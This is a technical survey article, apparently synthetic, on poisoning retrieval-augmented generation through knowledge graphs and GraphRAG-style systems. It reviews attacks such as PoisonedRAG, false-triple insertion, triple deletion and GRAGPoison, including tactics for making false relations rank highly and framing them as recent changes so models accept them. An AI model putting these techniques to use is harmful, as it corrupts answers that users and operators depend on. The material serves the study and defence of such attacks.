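# Poisoning of knowledge-graph retrieval in retrieval-augmented generation, and how to detect it

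## Retrieval from documents and from graphs, and how it is poisoned

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches outside material and gives it to a language model along with the user's question. A model on its own has no information later than its training data and can state falsehoods fluently. Retrieved documents help with both problems, and an operator can update them without any retraining.

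Most retrieval-augmented generation systems retrieve passages of text, but some retrieve from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things. The graph may already exist, as with Wikidata, a public knowledge base that its users can edit, or a language model may build it from a collection of documents. Either way, outsiders can often write to the store and so change the system's answers without altering the model. Researchers call this poisoning and have studied it mostly for text passages. With a graph, an attacker can corrupt the links as well as the wording of a document, so a defender has to decide whether filtering documents is enough or whether the graph needs its own checks.

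### Triples, paths and schema

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple: a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, write the whole graph as G = (E, R, T), where E is the set of entities, R the set of relations and T the set of triples, so that T ⊆ E × R × E. One of their examples is the question of which country the film *Manchester By The Sea* was shot in. Three triples are enough to answer it:

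- (Manchester By The Sea, filmed in, Manchester)
- (Manchester, located in, Massachusetts)
- (Massachusetts, part of, United States)

"Manchester" is the small town in Massachusetts that gave the film its name. The triples, joined end to end, form a reasoning path from an entity in the question to an answer. The sequence of relations alone (filmed in, located in, part of) is the relation path, a pattern that a program can search for elsewhere in the graph. A subgraph is any selection of the graph's triples, together with their entities and relations. A schema is a set of rules about which kinds of entity a relation may join. For example, "filmed in" runs from a film to a place, so a triple with Massachusetts as its head and "filmed in" as its relation would break the schema.

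### One question through three pipelines

Passage retrieval is the simplest case. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two steps. In the first step, an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a vector (its embedding), processes every passage in the store. A second encoder, or sometimes the same one, embeds the film question when it arrives. The retriever scores each passage P against the question Q as Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(P)), where f_Q and f_T are the question and passage encoders and Sim is typically a dot product or a cosine. It keeps the k highest-scoring passages, where k is often five. In the second step, the model receives the question with those passages, perhaps a review of the film, a page on Massachusetts towns and a page on the English city of Manchester, and writes an answer. The retriever ranks passages only by similarity and does not check whether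 they are true.

KG-RAG retrieves from a graph that already exists as triples. The system finds the part of the graph relevant to the question, and the model answers from the question and that subgraph. Retrievers differ in how they find the subgraph. RoG, one of the four systems that Zhao and colleagues attacked, uses a language model tuned on the graph to propose relation paths, then looks up the paths in the graph that match. For the film, it might propose (filmed in, located in, part of) and arrive at the United States. GCR constrains the model during generation so that it can produce only paths that exist in the graph, but this doesn't protect against a false triple that someone has added to the graph. SubgraphRAG scores triples one at a time, partly by their position relative to the entity in the question, and turns the highest scorers into text for the model.

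A GraphRAG-type system starts from documents and builds the graph itself. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of Microsoft's GraphRAG. The system first splits each document into chunks. For each chunk, a language model lists the entities and relationships it finds and writes a short description of each one. These descriptions can include the model's own inferences. In one worked example, the source text states that one company acquired another in 2016 and that the acquired company has just listed its shares. The model's description states that the buyer owned the acquired company from 2016 until the listing, which the text never states outright.

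The same entity usually turns up in many chunks, so the system then merges the instances into one node, combines their descriptions and has the model summarise the result. Repeated relationships become a single edge whose weight is the number of repeats. Edge and colleagues matched entities by exact name, so the Massachusetts town and the English city would share a node if articles about them both wrote just "Manchester". That error could lead to a wrong answer to the film question even without an attacker.

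The system then runs Leiden, an algorithm that finds clusters of densely connected nodes, and runs it again inside each cluster to produce a hierarchy of communities. The model writes a summary of each community. GraphRAG uses global retrieval for broad questions, such as what the main themes of a collection are. The model drafts a partial answer from each batch of community summaries and scores each draft from 0 to 100 for helpfulness. GraphRAG then drops the drafts that scored zero and combines the highest-scoring ones into one reply.

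The film question calls for local retrieval, which *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes. The system compares the question with the entity descriptions in the graph, rather than with the original chunks, and collects the most relevant entities, relations, community summaries and pieces of source text. It puts all four into the model's context, giving priority to relations attached to well-connected entities.

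The second common example, *LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2024), keeps the extraction and merging but retrieves entities and relations directly, without working through communities. Each entity and relation has a key for searching and a value, a paragraph that summarises what the documents say about it. An entity's key is its name, while a relation can have several keys, including broad themes. When a question arrives, a model draws specific and general keywords from it. The system searches the entity index with the specific keywords, such as the film's title (low-level retrieval), and the relation index with the general ones, perhaps "filming locations" (high-level retrieval). It adds the immediate neighbours of whatever it finds. According to the formal account in *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), it then cuts the result to a fixed length and attaches the source chunks. When a new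 document arrives, LightRAG runs the same extraction on it and takes the union of the old and new graphs, so the document's content can attach to entities that have been in the graph from the start.

A defender has something different to inspect in each of the three designs. A passage reaches the model as its author wrote it, while a triple from an existing graph arrives as a bare claim. In a GraphRAG-type system, a language model writes each entity description, often from several documents, so the description's provenance (the record of its sources) may list many documents.

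### What the attacker changes

Inference-time poisoning corrupts the material a model reads when it answers, while leaving its weights unchanged. For the film question, the single false triple (Manchester, located in, England) can be enough. If the graph already holds (England, part of, United Kingdom), the false triple gives the film a second reasoning path that has the same shape as the true one but ends in the wrong country. Zhao and colleagues use an edge between Manchester and England as their illustration. The false triple contains only names already in the graph and follows the schema. To poison a GraphRAG-type system, the attacker would have to write a document from which the extraction step produces the false triple.

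Training-data poisoning instead targets the model or the retriever. The attacker plants examples in its training data, and the damage stays in the weights. Zou and colleagues point out that this is hard when the operator uses a model from a large company. Inference-time poison is easier to plant and to remove. Deleting it restores the old answers, though in a GraphRAG-type system the operator must also rebuild every description that drew on it.

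Prompt injection differs from poisoning in that the injected text gives the model an order rather than false evidence. Zou and colleagues argue that orders are easier to detect and that prompt injection does not account for the retriever. In practice the two overlap, because an attacker can put an order in a document and get the document retrieved. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested five single-document attacks on eight models, and a direct instruction-style text succeeded on 91% to 99% of questions against GPT-5.2, more than any of the subtler methods. The distinction still matters for defence, because a filter that looks for commands would miss a poisoned text that only states that Manchester is in England.

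Older work on poisoning knowledge graphs targeted knowledge-graph embeddings. An embedding is a set of vectors, one for each entity and relation, that a program learns from the triples so that true triples score higher than false ones. People usually use it for link prediction, which means guessing facts missing from the graph. An attacker who alters triples before training distorts the vectors, which leads to bad predictions. In RAG, a false triple can do harm without this training step, because the retriever fetches it and the model receives it as input. Liang and colleagues add that conventional graph attacks assume the attacker can see the graph and change it directly, whereas someone attacking a GraphRAG-type system writes prose and has to guess what graph the system will build from it.

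### What the attacker can do, and what counts as success

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can write, what they know and how much they can insert. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes the common one, in which the attacker can write to part of the knowledge source but cannot control users' questions and has little or no access to the retriever and the model. The exact assumptions vary between studies.

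| Study | What the attacker writes | What the attacker knows | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | New texts in a passage store | The target question; in one setting also the retriever's parameters | Five short texts per question by default |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | A new text in a passage store | The target question and its correct answer | One text of at most 100 words |
| Zhao and colleagues | New triples made of existing entities and relations | The question and the whole graph, but not the correct answer | A small fixed number of triples per question |
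| Liang and colleagues | New documents in the corpus behind the graph | The target questions only | A limited amount of text |

Write access is the most realistic assumption behind these attacks. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and insiders can edit a company's wiki. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Zhao and colleagues let the attacker only add facts, because many graphs require further permissions to edit or delete existing ones. They also assume the attacker can read the entire graph, which is reasonable for Wikidata but much less so for a hospital's private graph.

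Assuming that the attacker knows the question is a strong assumption, since real users phrase things in their own way. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks were weaker in multi-turn conversations, where the system rewrites each question before searching. Zhurekbay and colleagues had the system paraphrase single questions and saw little change. With one PoisonedRAG text against GPT-4o-mini, the success rates on three question sets went from 49%, 65% and 40% to 48%, 64% and 35%.

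Those percentages are attack success rates, the share of attacked questions on which the attack counts as successful. An untargeted attack succeeds when the system gives any wrong answer, and a targeted attack succeeds only when it gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose. Let X be the set of attacked questions, ŷ the system's answer, y the correct answer and y* the attacker's. Then

untargeted: ASR = (1/|X|) · Σ 1[ŷ ≠ y]

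targeted: ASR = (1/|X|) · Σ 1[ŷ = y*]

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues add denial of service, in which the attacker wants the system to refuse to answer.

An untargeted rate can overstate an attack's effect because it includes the mistakes a system makes anyway. The system that Zou and colleagues attacked answered 70% of its Natural Questions sample correctly before poisoning, so its untargeted rate would have been 30% without any attack. Zhurekbay and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only questions that the clean system gets right. Zhao and colleagues assign each question a set of wrong answers in advance, which lets them separate the effect of the attack from ordinary error.

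Targeted rates can overstate an attack's success, because most studies of passages count any response that contains the attacker's answer, even one that mentions the answer only to reject it. Zou and colleagues checked their rates by hand. With Google's PaLM 2, their default model, string matching gave 97% and human reading 98%, but with GPT-4 human reading lowered the rate from 97% to 92%.

### PoisonedRAG and what came after it

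PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues present as the first attack of its kind on RAG, is the baseline for most later work. For the attack to work, the retriever must return the poisoned text among its top k passages, and the model must produce the attacker's answer when given that text as context. Each poisoned text has two parts, one for each condition. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the question itself as the first part, so that the text closely matches the user's query. This leaves a trace, because the passage opens by repeating the query. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can instead optimise the wording of the first part until the similarity score is high.

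Poisoned text can be retrieved without being adopted, meaning used in the final answer. Zou and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a set of questions with a Wikipedia-based store of 2.7 million texts. When they inserted copies of the question with no false claim attached, the retriever returned all of them, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time. False texts without the copied question took about half of the retrieved places and succeeded on 69% of questions. Combining the two raised the rate to 97%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the false texts alone succeeded 100% of the time. Studies such as *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measure only whether poison gets into the retrieved set, so their figures cannot be read as rates of wrong answers.

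PoisonedRAG's attack succeeded on 97% of target questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO, a dataset built from web searches. Each dataset supplied 100 target questions, and the model was PaLM 2. These results reflect the systems of the time and the experiment's set-up. The attacker inserted five texts per question and the retriever returned five, so 96% of the texts retrieved for Natural Questions were poisoned. The main objection in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) is that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more poisoned texts than texts with the correct answer. The 2025 paper proposes CorruptRAG, an attack designed to need only one poisoned text per question.

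Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini and got a 62% success rate on Natural Questions. Poison again filled 96% of the retrieved places, so retrieval does not explain the fall. The model, the target questions and the way of judging success were all different. When they then enlarged the stores, the results dropped steeply.

| Question set | Original store | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
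|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |

This protection comes from the correct answers in the added texts, not from the size of the store. Those texts compete with the poison for the five places and contradict it when both get in. The original stores already held millions of texts, and the attacks still succeeded. There is little evidence on the effect of size alone. *ToxicRAG* (2026) varies the number of random background documents on HotpotQA and finds its own attack less sensitive to the change than a version of CorruptRAG, but this comes from a single run with no error bars. Adding many correct texts does not stop every attack either. Another version of CorruptRAG, which presents the true answer as out of date, still succeeded on 44% of questions in the large MS-MARCO expansion.

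*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks lose much of their effect when a system takes the ordinary steps of splitting documents into chunks and reranking the results, but that an attack designed for those steps regains much of it. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) notes that chunk size can either concentrate the poison or dilute it.

PoisonedRAG succeeds less often against newer models on average, with large exceptions. With one poisoned text per question, Zhurekbay and colleagues recorded success rates from 25% to 73% across eight models and three question sets. The mean was about 55% for the four small or cheap models and about 43% for the four they class as frontier. Newer frontier models were not always more resistant. The attack succeeded on 33%, 44% and 25% of questions in the three sets against GPT-4o, 55%, 66% and 40% against the later GPT-5.2,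 and 46%, 46% and 30% against GPT-5.5. The wording of the poisoned text matters at least as much as the model. Against GPT-5.5, one CorruptRAG text per question, written as an update to older sources, succeeded on 76%, 91% and 69% of questions, roughly double PoisonedRAG's rates.

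## Inserting false facts into an existing knowledge graph

An attacker who can write to an existing knowledge graph can poison it by adding a triple, without composing a persuasive text. The retriever handles the new triple like any other. In the film example, the only false step on the path to the United Kingdom is (Manchester, located in, England), since the crew did film in Manchester and England is part of the United Kingdom. But that triple is true of a different Manchester, so someone who checked the three triples one by one could easily accept them all.

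### How one triple completes a path

Zhao and colleagues automated this idea. For each question, GPT-4 suggests five answers that are wrong but plausible, and a program matches them to entities already in the graph. Another language model, tuned on the graph, proposes relation paths that a KG-RAG system might follow. The program walks along each relation path from the entity in the question, using true triples, and stops one step before the end. There it adds a triple that leads to a wrong answer. For a relation path (r₁, …, rₗ), the result is

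e₀ –r₁→ e₁ –r₂→ … –rₗ→ â

where e₀ is the entity in the question and â is the wrong answer. Only the last triple is false.

The film illustration doesn't quite follow this procedure, because its false triple is in the middle of the path. The program would have gone from the film to Manchester to Massachusetts and then added (Massachusetts, part of, United Kingdom). That triple also completes a path, but a person, or a model with some general knowledge, could reject it much more easily. When a path has only one relation, the false triple is even harder to hide, because it joins the question's entity directly to the wrong answer, with no true triples around it.

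Sometimes the graph has few or no true triples that match the start of a path. The program then picks a random entity as a bridge and inserts false triples on both sides of it, so some of the poisoned paths contain at least two false triples. A random bridge can be the wrong type of entity, such as a person where the relation requires a place, and a check against the schema might detect that.

### The effect on four systems

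Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of questions to be answered from Freebase, a large general-purpose knowledge graph. WebQSP has 1,628 test questions, and about 65% of them need only one triple to answer. CWQ has 3,531, most of which need two or more. Each question comes with a prepared subgraph of about 4,200 triples on average. The attacker could add up to four false triples for each wrong answer, or 20 per question, which is about 0.5% of an average subgraph, but could not see the retriever, the model or its answers. For comparison, the researchers inserted 20 random false triples per question, made by replacing the other end of true triples about the question's entity.

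The attack inserted the poison directly into the prepared subgraphs, so the experiment doesn't test whether an edit to the full graph would have reached them. It probably would have in most cases, because a subgraph contains every triple within a set distance of the question's entity and the attack makes its edits close to that entity.

About half of the WebQSP questions have more than one correct answer, so the scores compare the system's set of answers with the set of correct answers. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the system gives. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Exact match counts only questions where the two sets are identical. All figures below are percentages.

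| System and question set | F1, clean | F1, random triples | F1, attack | Exact match, clean | Exact match, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 70.34 | 67.38 | 38.06 | 45.76 | 8.85 |
| RoG, CWQ | 54.86 | 49.83 | 36.45 | 47.18 | 26.71 |
| GCR, WebQSP | 71.07 | 70.11 | 63.94 | 44.29 | 34.52 |
| GCR, CWQ | 52.31 | 50.02 | 46.93 | 36.82 | 31.44 |
| SubgraphRAG, WebQSP | 66.94 | 66.06 | 50.22 | 51.29 | 27.52 |
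| SubgraphRAG, CWQ | 49.74 | 47.38 | 41.82 | 41.57 | 32.91 |
| G-retriever, WebQSP | 52.39 | 52.20 | 46.31 | 31.88 | 25.86 |

G-retriever has no CWQ result because processing the data would have taken more than 100 hours. SubgraphRAG's exact match fell by 46% on WebQSP and 21% on CWQ, relative to its clean scores. (The paper's running text gives 65% and 34%, which do not match its own table.)

Although RoG's exact match fell from 45.76 to 8.85, the attack mostly added wrong answers to the right ones instead of replacing them. On WebQSP, precision fell from 74.00 to 34.16, but recall fell only from 76.06 to 63.86. RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 75.61% of the questions, down from 85.87%. Zhao and colleagues formally define the attacker's goal as a set of answers that leaves out the correct one, and by that standard the attack raised the failure rate by about ten percentage points.

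In one of their examples, the question is which language people speak in the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government post. The country is Chile, and the answer key lists five languages. Before the attack, RoG answered "Spanish", with a precision of 1, a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. After the attack, it answered Italian, German, French and Spanish, in that order. Recall was unchanged, but precision fell to 0.25 and F1 to 0.22. Spanish was still in the list, but a user who took only the first answer would get a wrong one.

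The top answer therefore better reflects what many users would see. RoG's top answer was one of the attacker's for about 43% of questions in both WebQSP and CWQ. The figure was 14% on WebQSP and 19% on CWQ for GCR, 19% and 29% for SubgraphRAG, and 15% on WebQSP for G-retriever. GCR and SubgraphRAG lost less accuracy on CWQ than on WebQSP, but gave the attacker's answers more often on CWQ. One likely reason is that they already got more CWQ questions wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy.

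The random triples help separate the effect of the paths from the effect of clutter. On WebQSP, RoG lost about 3 points of F1 to random triples and 32 to the attack. The gap is much smaller on CWQ, where GCR lost 2.3 points to random triples and 5.4 to the attack. A good part of GCR's loss there might therefore have come from any false triples near the question's entity.

### Why RoG lost the most

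RoG uses one graph-tuned model both to propose relation paths and to write the answer. In GCR, the graph-tuned model only proposes paths and candidate answers, and a general-purpose model (GPT-3.5-turbo in these tests) chooses the final answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this separation protects GCR, because the general-purpose model can reject a candidate that contradicts what it learned in training.

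Their own results cast doubt on that explanation. In a separate test, they kept RoG's retrieval but had GPT-3.5-turbo write the answers. F1 on WebQSP still fell by 36%, compared with 10% for GCR, which used the same model for its final answers. The general-purpose model can't account for most of GCR's advantage, so the difference probably comes from what each system retrieved and passed to the model.

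The design of the attack may explain more. The attacker chose where to insert false triples using the same published model that RoG uses to propose paths, so the false triples sat along the routes RoG was most likely to search. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is still a black-box attack, since the attacker never observes the deployed system. But in the RoG tests the attacker happened to have a copy of one of RoG's main parts, so the lower figures for the other systems are a better guide to what an attacker without such a copy could achieve.

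G-retriever uses a neural network to encode a subgraph as vectors, which it gives to its model. Zhao and colleagues think this makes the poison harder to control than when triples are written out as text. G-retriever also had the lowest clean F1 of the four systems, so its score had less room to fall. SubgraphRAG's losses were between those of RoG and GCR.

### Retrieved but not adopted

Zhao and colleagues counted how often false triples reached the model in two of the systems, RoG and SubgraphRAG. For over 90% of the questions, the retriever returned at least one false triple that pointed to a wrong answer. The systems repeated these wrong answers less often. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave a false answer for only about half of the questions where it had retrieved one. When a reply did contain false answers, they usually made up a large share of it.

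Poison makes up a larger share of what the model receives than of the whole subgraph. In the Bachelet example, RoG retrieved seven paths after the attack, and six of them led to false answers. PoisonedRAG crowded out true passages in much the same way. Even so, RoG's answer left out Dutch and Portuguese, two of the five false languages it had retrieved. Adding more poison brought diminishing returns, and beyond four triples per wrong answer the scores hardly changed.

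The model that writes the answer is the last component that can reject a false triple. Zhao and colleagues compared six such models on WebQSP, using RoG's retrieval for all of them.

| Model writing the answer | F1, clean | F1, attack | Relative loss | Exact match, clean | Exact match, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 41.00 | 22.78 | 44% | 7.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.20 | 32.02 | 41% | 26.78 | 5.77 |
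| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.51 | 36.19 | 36% | 31.02 | 3.87 |
| GPT-4 | 61.33 | 37.31 | 39% | 41.34 | 8.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 57.69 | 33.00 | 43% | 41.94 | 11.81 |
| RoG's graph-tuned model | 70.34 | 38.06 | 46% | 45.76 | 8.85 |

They conclude that models with stronger graph reasoning are more sensitive to poisoning. This is plausible, because a model trained to follow the graph's paths may rely less on its own knowledge when a path is false, but the evidence is thin. The graph-tuned model lost the most F1 in both absolute and relative terms, but it had the highest F1 both before and after the attack. Its relative loss was not the largest on other measures. For example, the share of questions with a correct top answer fell by 39% for the graph-tuned model and 47% for GPT-4. The fairest comparison is probably with Llama-2-7B-chat, because RoG's graph-tuned model is also built on Llama 2 at the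 same size. F1 fell by 46% for RoG's model and 44% for Llama-2-7B-chat, so tuning on the graph greatly improved accuracy without making the model much more sensitive to poisoning in relative terms.

### Newer models

All six of those models are old. Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on newer ones in *Oracle Poisoning*, but they attacked a different kind of system, in which an AI agent (a model that decides for itself when to use a tool) queries a graph and reasons from the result. The graph was a company's working record of how pieces of software connect, with 42 million nodes. The researchers added three false nodes, including a function that supposedly cleans user input before it reaches a database. They then asked the agent whether the code was protected against SQL injection, in which an outsider slips database commands into an input field.

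The experiment tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In all 269 completed trials, the model accepted that the protection existed. This total includes answers that accepted the claim with reservations. A stricter count lowers the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 80% and leaves the other eight at 100%. Most of these trials used a tool that always returned the same poisoned result, so they measured only whether the model accepted the claim once it was retrieved. A repeat with a live database gave nearly identical rates.

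Acceptance depended heavily on the wording of the question, and also on how carefully the false nodes were made. When the researchers asked for a general analysis of the code's security instead of a yes or no, acceptance dropped to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models rejected false nodes with suspicious names, but they accepted more carefully made ones with small flaws in 15% to 32% of trials.

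These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, because a model's training data may show that Massachusetts is not in the United Kingdom but wouldn't cover a company's private code. The clean graph also had nothing about the invented function, so no true fact competed with the false ones. When the researchers gave three of the models a second tool that searched the source code and found no such function, two of them never accepted the graph's claim in ten trials each, and GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of eight. In another test, three models recommended obviously insecure planted code in only 0% to 20% of trials. The newer models could reject a false fact when another source or their training contradicted it, but otherwise they had little defence.

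How the false facts reach the model can also matter. GPT-5.1 accepted the false claim in every trial when it came through a tool and in none when the same data appeared as text in the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o accepted it almost every time either way. RoG, GCR and SubgraphRAG put their triples into the prompt as text, so the text condition matches them more closely. In that condition, the result depends heavily on the model.

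### When no model weighs the evidence

Some systems that answer questions from a graph have no generation step. A model translates the question into SPARQL, a query language for graphs, and a database runs the query and returns whatever matches. Any false fact that the query retrieves therefore becomes part of the answer. For example, if someone adds a second capital to France, a query for the capital of France returns both cities.

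*LoSA* (Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) attacked a system of this type, MST5, by deleting true triples rather than adding false ones. The attack finds the correct answer to a question and removes a few triples that connect to it through the relations in the query. A deletion can produce a false answer as well as an empty one. For example, if the query asks for the longest river and the triple with that river's length is gone, the database returns the second longest. The attack worked best on questions like this, which compare or combine several facts.

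Pokharel and colleagues tested 208 questions on copies of Wikidata and DBpedia, a graph drawn from Wikipedia. They counted an attack as successful only if the system returned a different answer, not an empty one. Attacks succeeded most often with up to seven deletions, which changed the answers to 33.3% of questions on DBpedia and 11.4% on Wikidata. If empty answers count too, the figures rise to about 70% and 60%. With more deletions, the rate of false answers fell because more queries returned nothing. The researchers attribute Wikidata's lower rate partly to redundancy, since it often records the same information in several ways. The Wikidata results also vary unevenly, from 9.8% with three deletions to 5.6% with five and 11.4% with seven, so the exact peak isn't very informative.

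An attacker who can delete facts is stronger than the one Zhao and colleagues assumed. Deletion leaves a gap instead of a false triple, and someone would have to compare the graph with an older copy or another source to notice it.

### Why link prediction reacts differently

One added triple usually does less damage than this in link prediction, which uses embeddings to guess missing facts. In *LLMAtKGE*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose one triple to delete or add for each target fact, without access to the embedding model. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1/rank for the correct entities. They targeted only facts that every embedding model had ranked first, so the score started at 1.

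On WN18RR, a graph of word meanings, deleting one chosen triple per fact lowered the score of the embedding model DistMult to 0.21, while deleting a random one lowered it to 0.88. The graph often stores a relation in both directions, so deleting the reverse triple removes the best evidence for the target fact. Adding a chosen false triple had a much smaller effect, with DistMult scoring 0.92, compared with 0.97 after a random addition. On FB15k-237, a graph taken from Freebase, DistMult scored 0.67 after a chosen addition and 0.66 after a random one. The largest gap on that graph was for TransE, another embedding model, which scored 0.65 after a chosen addition and 0.74 after a random one.

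In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues tried to damage link prediction as a whole rather than for particular facts. Their attacker sees only the plausibility scores that a model gives to triples. The researchers simulated these scores with a stand-in model. The attacker uses triples from one score band to corrupt 2%, 4% or 6% of the training data, which does damage once the operator retrains the model. Across eight models and five graphs, the largest drop in mean reciprocal rank was 44.5%, compared with 30.9% when the attacker chose triples at random. Most drops were below 20%. The comparison is also biased in the attack's favor, because for each setting the researchers compared the most damaging of ten score bands with a single random strategy.

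An embedding model learns from all the triples together, so the others usually outweigh one false addition. A KG-RAG system gives a model only a handful of retrieved triples as evidence for an answer, so a false one among them can have more influence. The small effects of added triples in the older literature therefore don't show that KG-RAG is safe, and defences designed for embeddings may not protect it.

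### Who can edit the graph

Public graphs are the easiest for an attacker to reach. In *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata*, Crescenzi, Fernandez and colleagues (2017) write that anyone can create and edit content on Wikidata, and warn that vandalism can spread to search engines and other systems that rely on it. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, count Wikidata among the graphs that restrict editing and deletion. If Crescenzi and colleagues' description still holds, an attacker on Wikidata could do more than Zhao and colleagues assumed.

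Researchers have studied vandalism in Wikidata for more than a decade. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) traces the work back to a 2015 collection of vandalism cases drawn from Wikidata's full edit history up to that time. A 2016 detector used 47 features of the edit and the user who made it, many of them based on the concerns of the volunteers who patrol the site. Crescenzi and colleagues built a detector for a 2017 competition to pick out suspicious edits for people to review. Such tools give an operator some protection, but they are trained on past vandalism, and a single well-formed triple that joins two existing entities may look much more like an ordinary edit.

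Company graphs have fewer editors, but their access controls can be weak. In the system that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested, the tools that let agents query the graph shared one database login with read and write access, so any authenticated user could add or change facts for everyone. An outsider could get the same access by tricking an employee into running a query, or could corrupt the process that feeds data into the graph. Making the shared login read-only prevents direct changes through these tools with little downside, but it doesn't protect the data feed. The researchers also judged, from public documentation alone, that four other code-analysis products had some or all of the same weaknesses.

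The evidence for real attacks is much weaker than the evidence that attacks are possible. Pokharel and colleagues write that coordinated misinformation campaigns have targeted Wikidata, but they cite only a Wikipedia list of political editing incidents on Wikipedia, not Wikidata. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues poisoned a working company graph, but in a controlled test, and they removed the nodes they had added. Neither they nor Zhao and colleagues report an outsider changing the answers of a deployed KG-RAG system.

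## Writing documents that corrupt a graph extracted from them

An attacker who adds a triple directly to an existing graph controls exactly what that triple says, but in a GraphRAG-type system the attacker can only write text, from which a language model extracts entities and relations. To poison the film question this way, the attacker would have to write a document about Manchester that gets through three steps. The extraction model has to turn it into the edge (Manchester, located in, England). The merging step has to attach that edge to the node the film already points to, rather than to a separate node such as "Manchester, UK". Retrieval then has to rank the false edge highly enough against the true edge to Massachusetts for it to reach the model that answers the question.

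Zou and colleagues did not design PoisonedRAG's texts for these steps, and they succeed less often against graphs than against passage stores. Later researchers have designed attacks that account for these steps. Two add documents, one changes a few words in existing documents, and one needs only a message to an AI agent.

### One false relation for several questions

GRAGPoison, the attack in *GraphRAG under Fire*, corrupts a relation that several questions depend on. Liang and colleagues illustrate it with two questions about the malware Stuxnet: how to mitigate it and how to detect it. In the clean graph, both questions go through the same edge, and the attack adds a competing one:

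- true: (Stuxnet, uses, DLL Injection)
- false: (Stuxnet, uses, Process Hollowing)

Both are techniques for hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program, and each has its own countermeasures. A system that follows the false edge gives advice on process hollowing, which is the wrong technique. The advice may be accurate for process hollowing because the other edges on the path are true. PoisonedRAG would need separate false texts for the two questions.

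The attacker can't see the graph, so they have to guess which relations the questions share. A language model breaks each target question into steps and lists the entities and relations that an answer would probably need. A program then picks the relation that the most questions share, sets those questions aside, and repeats until it has covered them all. Neither Stuxnet question mentions DLL injection, so the attacker may guess the wrong technique and compete with an edge that isn't in the graph.

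The attack gets the false entity retrieved by wording the false relation like the true one and changing only the second entity. Both questions resemble a true sentence about the techniques Stuxnet uses, so they resemble the false version almost as closely. The poisoned text therefore lacks the trace that PoisonedRAG leaves when it copies the question into the text.

GraphRAG ranks relations separately from entities, so getting the false entity retrieved is not enough. It puts relations that join two retrieved entities ahead of relations that touch only one, then ranks each group by how many connections the entities have. It ranks communities by how many retrieved entities they contain. The relations and community of a false entity with few connections would therefore rank low. To prevent this, the attack adds supporting entities and links each one to both Process Hollowing and Stuxnet. In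 the example, one supporting entity is Process Creation, a way to detect process hollowing. The extra links raise the false entity's rank and fill its community with entities that are likely to be retrieved for the questions.

The model may still receive both the true and the false relation and detect the contradiction. GRAGPoison therefore presents the false relation as a recent change. The text dates the change, states that the old relation no longer holds and gives a reason. The date falls after the model's training data ends, so the model can't check the claim against what it learned in training.

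Liang and colleagues measured how much each part of the attack contributes, in tests where the attacker knew which part of the graph each question used. Using three supporting relations instead of none raised success by 40% to 60%, apparently in percentage points, while going from five to ten added only about 1%. Removing the date lowered success by 18.3 points on average, removing the reason by 11.6 and the statement that the old relation had ended by 7.0. The date mattered more for the cybersecurity questions (32.9 points) than for the medical ones (4.9). Spreading the texts for one relation across the corpus also helped a little, because the extraction model can miss a relation that appears in only one chunk.

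### How well the false relations worked

The main experiment used four sets of about 300 questions each. Most questions needed two relations to answer, and the attacker had to guess the relations. GPT-4o wrote the poisoned text, and GPT-4o-mini was the model inside GraphRAG.

| Question set | Success, PoisonedRAG | Success, GRAGPoison | False relation in reply | Questions per poisoned relation | Poison tokens per question, PoisonedRAG | Poison tokens per question, GRAGPoison |
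|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 57.6% | 89.2% | 91.9% | 3.4 | 148.3 | 122.3 |
| Geographic | 59.3% | 76.1% | 81.1% | 3.4 | 154.2 | 104.7 |
| Medical | 58.9% | 75.8% | 82.3% | 3.2 | 164.8 | 133.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.4% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 2.3 | 138.4 | 116.5 |

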